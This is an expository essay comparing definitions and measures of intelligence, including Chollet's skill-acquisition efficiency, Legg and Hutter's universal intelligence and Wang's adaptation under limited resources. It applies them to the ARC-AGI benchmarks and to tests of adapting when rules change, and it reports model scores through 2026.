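Yudkowsky's optimisation power measures how improbably good an outcome is, so all three systems would score the same if they sorted the parcels equally well. Chollet's formula instead measures the rate at which a system gains skill. Yudkowsky comes closer to Chollet when he divides optimisation power by the resources or earlier optimisation behind it. But Chollet counts only information, so buying a faster computer would not lower a system's score.

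### Chollet's case against universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure has no term for priors or experience, so built-in habits can raise an agent's score as much as learning does. In Chollet's view, this repeats the mistake of measuring skill rather than how efficiently an agent acquires it.

A defender can reply that developers can write a solution to chess but not one for every computable environment, so an agent that succeeds in nearly all of them must be able to learn. This reply is less convincing because most of the weight goes to a few very simple environments, which developers could prepare an agent for. Even then, the agent would have to recognise which environment it was in, since behaviour that earns rewards in one may lose them in another.

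Chollet also objects that universal intelligence has no human reference point. He doubts that people are general in the sense Legg and Hutter have in mind. People are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look mathematically similar, but our ancestors had little reason to look for long routes. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialised, and that researchers who want human-like AI should measure it on tasks that matter to people.

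Insa-Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, in which people did no better than Q-learning, is consistent with this criticism. Legg and Hutter could reply that Chollet's own definition reintroduces the examiner's preferences, since someone has to choose the scope, thresholds and weights. Their measure requires only the choice of a reference machine.

Chollet's formula also needs a reference machine, and nobody can compute it exactly because it is built from Kolmogorov complexities. His choice seems better for comparing people with machines, because the scope can at least be stated and debated. It is less useful for a system whose abilities are very unlike ours.

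A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, doubts that everything we call intelligence is efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough to justify a test of how efficiently something learns.

### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet designed a test that holds some of the terms in his formula roughly constant, instead of trying to calculate them. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, gives everyone the same few examples of each puzzle and requires little prior knowledge.

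Each puzzle has two to five pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to extend a diagonal line until it meets an obstacle and then bounce it off. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. The answer must be right in every cell, and since even a ten-by-ten grid can be coloured in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, random guessing has almost no chance of success.

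The test assumes what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of ideas that people have from birth or acquire very early. These include the ideas that objects persist and can push each other, that some things act for a purpose, that one can count small numbers, and that shapes can be symmetrical or contain other shapes. No puzzle requires language or facts about the world, because a test that required English would measure how much English a system had seen as well as how well it learned.

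This is a static test, and its score is the percentage of puzzles solved, which isn't calculated with Chollet's formula. He listed several weaknesses in 2019. He wrote that the test doesn't measure the generalisation difficulty of its puzzles, and that nobody had shown that scores predict anything else. He also noted that the puzzles might be too few or too alike, and that his list of Core Knowledge might not match what people start with.

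ARC-AGI-1 was very hard for machines for several years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people solved 97% and 98% of the private puzzles, while the winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved 20%. By early 2024 the best score was still only about 34%, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold. Entrants to that year's contest reached 55.5% by adapting a model to each puzzle during the test. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model then scored 76% at an estimated $200 a puzzle, and 88% at $20,000.

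Brute-force search and repeated testing could raise scores more easily than Chollet had intended. In the 2020 contest, the entries collectively solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible programs. The organisers also used the same 100 private puzzles in four contests and gave out roughly 10,000 scores, so entrants could learn a little about the hidden puzzles each time a change to their program raised or lowered its score.

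### ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the contests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new version kept the format but made the puzzles harder to solve by trial and error. A typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has one rule, while the newer puzzles combine several. For example, the test-taker may have to cut out part of a grid, resize the shapes in it and fit them into holes of the same shape. In others, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, or the colour of an outline determines which of two rules applies. Some puzzles have their own symbols, such as rectangles with different numbers of holes that serve as a key for colouring other shapes.

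Chollet and colleagues tested the puzzles on 407 people in supervised sessions. They kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. On these puzzles, 75% of attempts succeeded, taking 2.7 minutes on average. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a longer average of about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the original test. Success was not clearly related to people's occupation or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. This supports the claim that the puzzles don't depend on special training, although puzzles that nobody could solve had already been removed.

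### From 3% to 95%

In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so this result was not evidence of real ability. Sixteen months later, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 95.0% for that model, 92.5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
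| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | Not given |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | Not given |

These results aren't all directly comparable. The contest used a private set of puzzles, while ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set that it has to send to the companies' systems. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of effort, whereas o3's score is for medium effort. But these differences could not explain a rise of more than 90 points. The newer systems can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, which o3 could not do on these puzzles.

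It is less clear whether they do so efficiently. In late 2025, Poetiq's system scored about 16 points more than Opus 4.5 but cost nearly 14 times as much. Without Astra's cost per puzzle, one can't tell how much of the later rise in scores came from better learning and how much from spending more on each answer.

How these costs compare with a person's depends on what one counts. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 trials got $115 to $150 a session, or about $5 for each of the roughly 26 test grids they attempted on average, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Most of that pays for people's time. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 2.7 minutes of thought would cost about a fiftieth of a cent. Opus 4.5 was cheaper than a person when compared with participants' pay, but about 12,000 times as expensive when compared with the brain's electricity.

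Chollet's formula doesn't measure cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes the computation a system uses from the experience it needs. In ARC-AGI-2, every test-taker gets the same demonstrations, so experience during the test hardly differs. The main unknown is what the system learned beforehand.

There is good evidence that some systems learned a lot about this kind of puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the NVARC team trained its winning entry on a large set of artificial puzzles. The entry cost only 20 cents a puzzle to run, but its skill clearly came from extensive training data. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a commercial model given the grids as numbers referred to the numbers by their ARC colours, though no one had told it which number stood for which colour. It had presumably seen ARC puzzles in training.

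Knowing the colour code doesn't solve a puzzle the model has never seen, but practice on thousands of similar puzzles may teach it which kinds of rule their designers like, so that it needs much less information from the demonstrations. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call this a new form of contamination, and conclude that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how well their knowledge covered the subject. In Chollet's terms, such practice raises the model's priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty, so solving the same percentage of puzzles should earn a lower intelligence score.

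Their report also contains evidence that vast training isn't necessary. Some networks with only seven million parameters, a thousandth as many as the Llama 2 model that compressed Wikipedia, achieved competitive results without pretraining on other data. These networks still learn from ARC puzzles, but they have far less knowledge to draw on than a commercial model.

The rise to 95% is therefore strong evidence of a new skill but weaker evidence of efficient learning. A developer could settle much of the question by training two copies of a model, one without any grid puzzles in its data, and comparing their scores. A new kind of puzzle would also help, because practice on the old format would be less useful. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person, which suggests that its ability isn't limited to coloured-grid rules.

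### Children, adults and crossing learning curves

Chen judges the definition mainly on how well it matches the everyday concept of intelligence. He says that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, and concludes that the definition would rank people as far less intelligent than machines. But Chollet's formula measures how much experience a system needs to learn a skill, not how long it takes. A system that needs hundreds of thousands of items to reach a skill has used a great deal of experience if it keeps missing what they contain, and this lowers its score. Chen also describes the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power. It does ignore how much computing a system uses, but its main purpose is to penalise the use of data.

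His objection about children is harder to answer. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. Counting priors seems to make the problem worse, because an adult who learns something quickly often relies on earlier knowledge.

Whether a child or an adult scores higher depends partly on the range of tasks. When a family moves to France, a six-year-old may soon speak better French than her father. But he can learn to fill in a French tax return in an afternoon, while she can't yet learn it from any lesson of reasonable length and so scores zero for that task. Over a broad enough range of tasks, the adult could score higher. Even if scores did fall somewhat with age, that wouldn't be absurd. Chollet is trying to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and psychologists generally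 find that it declines during adulthood, while stored knowledge holds up better.

The father's score also depends on when the measurement starts. His previous 40 years of learning count as priors if it starts with the lesson, but as experience if it starts at birth. Chen raises a related problem when he notes that people learn continuously, while most AI systems learn only during a separate training phase. Testers have to decide whether to include that phase in the measurement.

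This choice can change the score, because priors can never exceed 1 but experience can. Suppose the slow parcel sorter has all but 50 bits of the solution after 9,000 of its 10,000 examples. If the tester starts measuring then, its priors are 0.95 and its remaining experience is 0.2. Its generalisation difficulty can be at most 0.05, since only 50 of the 1,000 bits are missing. Its score could then be as high as 0.9 × 0.05 / 1.15 = 0.039, more than twice the original 0.017. The system hasn't changed, but much of its wasteful training no longer counts as experience. A fair comparison would have to start measuring each system at the same stage, which is difficult when one is a person and the other a language model.

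Chen's last objection concerns learning curves, which show how skill grows with practice. One student may learn quickly and then slow down near the top, while another starts slowly and later overtakes the first. Chen argues that the definition rests on the false assumption that learning happens at a constant rate, and that it gives no way to decide which student is more intelligent.

| Skill reached | Hours needed by student A | Hours needed by student B |
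|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 95% | 60 | 30 |

If hours stand in for experience in this invented case, student A reaches 90% more efficiently and student B reaches 95% more efficiently. The formula doesn't require a constant rate of learning, because it uses only the total experience needed to reach the threshold. It gives a definite answer once someone sets that threshold, and Chollet recommends comparing systems at a fixed level of skill. But Chen is right that the ranking can depend on the level, and the definition includes no rule for choosing one.

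Chollet also offers a version of the formula that uses the highest skill each system can reach. This avoids picking a threshold, but it may compare one student's effort to reach 90% with the other's effort to reach 99%. A tester could instead report the whole curve, which would show where each student learns faster but would no longer give a single ranking.

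## Intelligence as adapting when familiar rules stop working

A system can learn a task efficiently, as Chollet's measure requires, and still do badly when the rules change, because it keeps doing what used to work. Some psychologists and AI researchers regard coping with such changes as the core of intelligence. They disagree about whether to judge the attempt to adapt or its results, and about whether limited time and memory belong in the definition.

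### From Stern to Wang

In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern described intelligence as a general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life. He also introduced the intelligence quotient, a child's mental age divided by their real age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. The quotient compared what children could already do at a given age, so it measured adaptability only indirectly.

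In 2009 the psychologist David Geary described the core of intelligence as anticipating variation and novelty and devising strategies to cope with them. This definition combines prediction with adaptability. By this standard, someone who forecasts a change well but cannot devise a way to cope with it is only partly intelligent.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, a definition he first published in 1995. A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has enough time to run that procedure. Wang thinks ordinary computation is enough when a system has both.

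He requires an intelligent system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open. A finite system has to manage its limited speed and memory. In real time, new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value with delay. An open system has to deal with whatever it is told or asked, even if this contradicts its beliefs or goes beyond its skills. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) similarly defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments with limited resources.

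By adaptation, Wang means adjusting to past experience, whether or not the adjustment turns out well. Suppose a commuter switches to a bridge that has been quicker all month, and it closes the next morning. The switch was still adaptive, because it made sense given what the commuter knew. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reply that success at tasks should play a larger role in the definition. In testing, the two views conflict less than they seem to, because sensible adjustments should succeed on average. A tester can therefore score results over many changes without penalising a system for one unlucky result.

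Wang's account also implies that the rules in such a test should change often enough to matter but slowly enough for a system to learn from the changes. If the rules never change, a fixed program is simpler and usually works better than an adaptive one. If they change completely at random, past experience doesn't help and neither approach works.

### The dispute over limited resources

Legg and Hutter list Wang's definition among several that mention limited resources. They call this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, every system already works under them, and the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they no longer faced those limits. Legg and Hutter also use their example of the rat with human-level abilities to argue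 that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources.

Wang's definition requires a system to cope when its resources fall short. The rat would meet this requirement as well as a person does, and the definition gives no reason to rank it higher than the person. The rat is a good argument against dividing a system's performance by the size of its brain or computer, but Wang doesn't propose that.

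The new kind of computer is harder for Wang to account for. He holds that a problem stops requiring intelligence once a system has the knowledge and resources to solve it by a fixed procedure. He uses this to explain why people often stop calling something AI once it works. But it also means a machine could need intelligence for a problem today and not after an upgrade, even though it would then solve the problem better.

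In a longer reply, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang argues that systems with limited resources work in fundamentally different ways from those with unlimited resources, and that giving a limited system more resources doesn't necessarily make it more like an unlimited one. He also points out that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people don't usually admire a solution found by checking every possibility.

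The dispute determines whether a test needs time limits. Suppose one system finds the shortest delivery route in three hours, while another finds a route 5% longer in ten seconds. Universal intelligence puts no limit on how long an agent takes over each action, so the first system scores higher. But if the vans leave in a minute, its answer comes too late. A test that followed Wang would set deadlines and send in new orders while the system was still working on the old ones. It would also vary the deadlines, because many programs have a fixed running time. Wang's example is a program that takes three seconds to run, so it gives the user no answer after two seconds and adds nothing to its answer if allowed seven.

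Testers can run such a test without choosing a definition, by measuring performance at several time limits and reporting all the results. They need to choose one only if they combine the results into a single number.

### A score or its rate of change

Wang's definition also gives testers a reason to measure how a system's ability changes over time. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) writes a system's problem-solving ability at time *t* as *S*(*t*) and its rate of change as *S*′(*t*). He calls *S*(*t*) "skill" and considers *S*′(*t*) closer to intelligence. An ordinary program's ability is constant, so its *S*′(*t*) is zero. A typical machine-learning system improves only during training, while an adaptive system never stops learning.

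He argues that skill is a rough guide to how fast people learn because they all start with similar abilities. Computers, however, can start at any level. If one system's score rises from 90 to 91 in six months while another's rises from 20 to 50, the first is more skilled but the second is learning 30 times as fast.

This comparison is unfair to the first system if the maximum score is 100, since it has little room to improve. The rate is also misleading just after a rule change. A system that had mastered the old rule may lose most of its score at once, which gives it a worse *S*′ than a system that had learned nothing and so has no gains to lose. To measure adaptation to changed rules, a tester has to track both the drop in score and the recovery.

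### Novel goals and trained achievement

In *Defining intelligence* (2024), Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. They classify success at familiar tasks as achievement or expertise, and concluded that there was more evidence of artificial achievement and expertise than of artificial intelligence.

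They criticise the other definitions from this standpoint. Legg and Hutter don't say the goals must be new. Chollet's definition centres on learning, which they consider only one part of intelligence. Wang's phrase "insufficient knowledge" suggests novelty, but they find adaptation too broad because many other things can help someone adapt.

To test for intelligence as they define it, Gignac and Szodorai require a standardised task that has objectively correct answers and is new to the test-taker. Ideally, the test-taker also doesn't know what type of question to expect. This is hard to guarantee for a language model, whose training data may include descriptions of the test.

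"Maximal" means the test should show the best a system can do, which may differ from what it usually does. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity. A tester would have to try different instructions and formats before concluding that an AI system can't do a task.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

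In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, propose a goal for the whole field of AI that centres on adaptation. They define this goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. Their measure is how quickly a system acquires new skills.

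They argue that people aren't truly general and only seem so to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player, but ordinary chess programs play far better. Because energy and computing power are limited, a system that concentrates them on a few tasks should do those tasks better than one that spreads them over every task. They therefore expect a system that specializes in folding proteins to do it better than one that also has to fold laundry.

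Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible" because no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments. This would be a serious problem for an engineering goal, but it matters less for a measure, which can rank two systems even if neither comes close to the maximum. They also mention that the ranking is hard to compute in practice, which is a stronger objection.

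Their own measure needs more detail before anyone can use it. They don't say how to decide which tasks are useful, and "speed" could mean hours, examples or computing power, and these can rank systems differently. The measure covers how fast a system learns a new task, but they propose no test in which the rules of a familiar task change. A system that learned each task quickly from scratch could score very well and still keep applying an outdated rule.

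### Noticing that a rule has failed

Someone whose old rule has stopped working has to notice that it has failed and stop using it before looking for another, while someone learning a task from scratch only has to find a rule that works. Past success with the old rule can make it harder to notice the failure and to stop using the rule.

Suppose a learner judges each action by its average result so far. One action has won 100 times in a row, and the learner knows that another wins half the time. If the first action then stops working altogether, the learner repeats it 100 times before its average falls to 50% and the alternative looks as good. A learner that averages only the last ten results reaches that point after five losses.

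Forgetting quickly also has a drawback when results depend partly on chance, because a short run of bad luck can make a learner drop a good rule. Suppose a rule gives the right answer 80% of the time while it holds and 25% after it has changed, and there is a 2% chance that it has just changed. Three wrong answers in a row would occur 0.8% of the time under the old rule and 42% of the time after a change, so they raise the probability of a change from 2% to about 52%. A good learner should then suspect a change, but not after a single wrong answer, which would raise the probability only to about 7%.

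Noticing a failure is thus largely a matter of prediction, since the learner has to know how often the rule should work. Acting on the failure takes more than prediction, because a system could correctly report that its rule had probably changed and still keep using it. Similarly, the models in Schmied and colleagues' button games often reasoned correctly and then chose the greedy action.

### Measuring recovery with a card-sorting test

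The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Esta Berg and David Grant introduced in 1948, is a standard test of how well people adapt when a familiar rule stops working. The cards differ in colour, shape and number of symbols. A person matches each card to one of four key cards, and the tester says only whether the match is right. The correct rule might be to match by colour. After ten right answers in a row, the tester switches to another rule, such as shape, without saying so. Psychologists call continuing to sort by the old rule a perseverative error, and people with frontal lobe damage tend to make many of them.

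The same design works for machines. The tester lets the system reach a steady level, changes the rule, and then measures how long the system takes to recover and how many right answers it loses in the meantime. In this invented example, each system sorts cards in blocks of ten.

| Right answers out of ten | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Cards 1–10 after the change | 1 | 6 | 3 |
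| Cards 11–20 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Cards 21–30 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Cards 31–40 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Right answers lost | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Cards before regaining the earlier level | 10 | 30 | 0 |

System A keeps using the old rule for most of the first block and then learns the new one. It recovers sooner than system B but gets more answers wrong overall. Which is better depends on the task. Making fewer mistakes may matter more if a single one could be fatal, but a system that has to be reliable again by the next day needs to recover quickly.

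System C scores perfectly on both measures because it did little better than guessing before the rule changed. The tester must therefore change the rule only after a system reaches a certain level of skill, as in the card-sorting test, where the rule changes after ten right answers in a row.

To separate adaptation from ordinary learning, the tester must also try a fresh copy of each system on the new rule alone. If a fresh copy of system B reaches nine out of ten after ten cards, then system B needed another 20 because it had learned the old rule first. Earlier learning could also help. A system that has learned to sort by colour might have learned that the rule concerns one feature of the card, and it would then find the shape rule faster than a beginner. Psychologists have to compare groups because they can't make a fresh copy of a person, as testers easily can with software.

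The kind of error also shows where a system gets stuck. If most of system A's nine errors fit the old rule, it was slow to detect the change or to give up the rule. If they fit neither rule, it had dropped the old one and was still searching for the new one. The tester should also report results for each change separately, because one change may prepare the system for more. Only the first change is novel by Gignac and Szodorai's standard.

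### AI systems and altered rules

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues published *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which tested language models on familiar tasks with altered rules, which they called counterfactual tasks. In one, the model added numbers in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100. In others, it used a version of Python that counts positions from one instead of zero, or judged chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check whether the models had understood the changed conditions. Across 11 tasks, GPT-4 and other models of the time usually kept some ability but did consistently worse than under the normal rules.

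The results suggest that much of the models' skill depended on the usual version of each task. They don't prove that the models couldn't reason, since people are also slower and less accurate in an unfamiliar number base. Because the researchers told the models the new rule, the experiment tests whether a system can set aside a habit when instructed to, but not whether it notices that the habit has stopped working.

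MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, gave models less warning. It slightly changed each of 279 difficult mathematics problems so that the original method no longer solved it. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some errors came from applying the old method without checking whether it still worked. The changes also made many problems harder, so the fall overstates how much accuracy the models lost by reusing familiar methods.

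In 2025, Guangfu Hao and colleagues gave the card-sorting test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models matched or exceeded people when they received the cards as text and reasoned step by step, but their results depended heavily on the format and the instructions. This supports Gignac and Szodorai's point about looking for a system's best performance. It is weaker evidence that the models can cope with novelty, because the test is decades old and widely described, so their training data probably included the fact that the rule changes without warning.

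Models have improved a great deal since then, as rising ARC-AGI-2 scores show. But the rule of an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle stays the same from the examples to the answer, so a high score doesn't show how a system behaves when a rule it has relied on fails. An unpublished card game whose rule changes without warning would test this more directly, especially if the rule stayed the same in some runs, so that a system couldn't score well just by expecting a change.

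### Does universal intelligence already cover changing rules?

Legg and Hutter could reply that adapting to changed rules needs no separate definition. Their measure, universal intelligence, covers every computable environment, including one that rewards sorting by colour for the first 60 cards and by shape after that. They find it hard to imagine a broader measure.

Wang objects that in their framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. The probability distribution that describes the environment does stay the same, but it can make what happens next depend on everything the agent has done. Similarly, each move in chess changes the position even though the rules stay fixed.

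Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, make a more careful version of the objection. They accept that actions can affect the environment, but say that these effects stay within limits set in advance, which leaves out cases where several agents develop their goals while interacting. Legg and Hutter could answer that a program can include another agent and the way its goals develop, if all of this is computable. Weinbaum and Veitas also want to explain how an agent and its goals come to exist. Neither universal intelligence nor a card-sorting test explains that.

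So the formula covers rule changes, but it doesn't treat them specially. A change lengthens the environment's program. Specifying a switch at card 734,219 takes about 20 extra bits, which reduces that environment's weight to roughly a millionth of its weight without the switch. But the switch could happen at many different points, so these environments together have much more weight than any one of them.

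The formula also adds up rewards from before and after a change. Suppose one system sorts 95 of 100 cards correctly before a change and 65 of 100 after it, while another sorts 80 correctly each time. Both get 160 right, so a measure based on total reward gives them the same score, even though the first had learned the old rule better and the second lost no accuracy when the rule changed. If the rule changed every 50 cards, the second system would probably score higher, because the first would have to recover three times instead of once.

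## Testing AI systems that act

A tester can reverse the ranking of two AI systems by changing the definition of intelligence. The invented results below compare two systems, a forecaster and a learner. The forecaster, which learned from a huge archive of records, predicts accurately but tends to stick with the first action that works. The learner predicts less accurately, but it tries more options, learns new tasks quickly and soon detects when a rule has changed.

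| Measure | Forecaster | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per event (lower is better) | 0.5 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Reward in a simple environment, weight 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reward in a more complex environment, weight 1/16 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total reward | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Trials needed to go from 20% to 80% success at a new task | 300 | 60 |
| Percentage points of skill gained per trial | 0.2 | 1 |
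| Right answers lost after a rule change | 40 | 12 |

The learner earns more reward, gains more skill from each trial and loses less when the rule changes, but a weather service should still choose the forecaster because it has the better log score. Both systems eventually reach 80% on the new task, so measuring only their final skill would show no difference between them.

The log scores here come from events that neither system can influence. A tester could also have each system predict the result of every action before taking it. If the forecaster predicted that the action it favours would do well, its inaccurate forecasts would partly explain its poor choices, but better forecasts wouldn't help if it predicted a bad result and took the action anyway.

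### What to sample, score and hold fixed

Each definition leads to a different kind of test.

| Definition | What to sample | What to score | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | Events or text from after the system's training | Log loss | The information available before each forecast |
| Universal intelligence | Environments, with simpler ones more often | Total reward | The reference machine, length of trials and format of the tasks |
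| Optimisation power | Possible outcomes, weighted by a baseline | How improbably good the result is by the system's own preferences | Tools, money and starting position |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Tasks that are new to the system and its developers | Skill gained for the prior knowledge and experience used | Prior knowledge, as far as possible, and the skill threshold |
| Adaptation | Familiar tasks whose rules change without warning | Right answers lost and time to recover | Skill before the change, and any deadlines |

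Some of these requirements conflict. Legg and Hutter would let a system use anything it already knows, while Chollet would count that knowledge against it. But one interactive test can serve several definitions if the tester logs every action. The log shows the total reward, the experience the system used and how long it took to recover from mistakes, which is much more information than a list of answers to fixed questions contains.

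### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games instead of the coloured-grid puzzles used in its two predecessors. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which changes only when the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell.

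Nobody explains the controls or what counts as winning. AI models are told little more than that they are playing a game and their goal is to win. A player might press a key and see a block move left, then steer the block into a shape and find that the shape changes colour. After enough experiments, the player may work out what ends the level. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. To do well, a player has to explore, work out how the game works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it.

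ARC Prize designed the games to keep systems from winning by luck or memory. A random player should solve any level after the easy first one no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Like the earlier puzzles, the games rely only on Core Knowledge, and they avoid letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". They also have to differ from one another. Two games are probably too alike if one program can solve both and is no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Gamez's measure discounts similar environments in much the same way.

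There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the contest. Academic researchers can generally use only the public games, which *Schema* (2026) used. The public games are easier than the others, so scores on them aren't comparable with official results.

The official score compares the number of actions a system uses with a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. If the baseline is *h* actions and the system uses *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. A system that uses twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. At five times as many, it scores 4% and ARC Prize stops the attempt. A system that beats the baseline can score a little more than 100%, up to a cap. Only moves in the game count, so time spent thinking doesn't affect the score. Restarting a level also counts as a move, as *Do Coding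 Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) points out.

Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. If the baseline for each level is 10 actions and a system completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions, its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%. Its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 6.25) / 15 = 11.25%, although it completed three-fifths of the levels. The overall score is the average across games.

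Chollet and colleagues treat action efficiency as learning efficiency. This is a reasonable approximation, but the move count includes both moves that the player learns from and moves that carry out a plan. A level might take 40 moves even for someone who already knows the rules. A person who finishes in 50 has used 10 moves to explore, while a system that finishes in 60 has used 20. The system scores 69%, but would score 25% if only exploratory moves counted.

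When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level on first seeing it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. It also mentions that models aren't told how ARC Prize scores them. A model that makes extra moves to check its theory therefore loses points without having been told that extra moves lower its score.

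### Which definitions the games follow

Most of the design follows Chollet's definition of intelligence. New games and the restriction to Core Knowledge limit how much a system can gain from what it already knows, and the number of actions is a proxy for experience.

The format is closer to Legg and Hutter's, since a system earns credit by reaching goals it has to discover. But ARC Prize gives all games equal weight instead of favouring simple ones, and it designed the games for people to play. These choices make the comparison with people more meaningful, but they also make the range of environments much narrower.

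A system could predict every frame correctly and still score zero if it never completed a level. The designers set the goals, so the score doesn't measure optimisation power.

The games test adaptation only partly. Players must handle new combinations of mechanics, but later levels mostly build on what they have learned instead of overturning it. The games also have no deadlines, whereas Wang's definition requires a system to work in real time. A variant could reverse two controls without warning halfway through a level and count the extra moves each player needed to recover.

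### From 0.50% to 99.9%

Scores on the semi-private games rose enormously within six months.

| Date | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test at release | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

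The first models after the release did no better than Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The rise to 62.7% on the Standard harness is the fairest measure of progress, because the conditions changed little.

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on the same day, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% reflects the harness, not an improvement in the model. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction.

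OpenAI had found in July that these features mattered, after wondering why GPT-5.6 Sol could finish the video game *Pokémon FireRed* but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. With its reasoning kept and compaction turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated one-sixth as much text.

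Memory apparently affected Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning it did before answering, which is adjustable in OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at the maximum setting. The article also criticises news reports, including The Next Web's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses.

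Astra, on the Provider Adapter at its maximum setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved.

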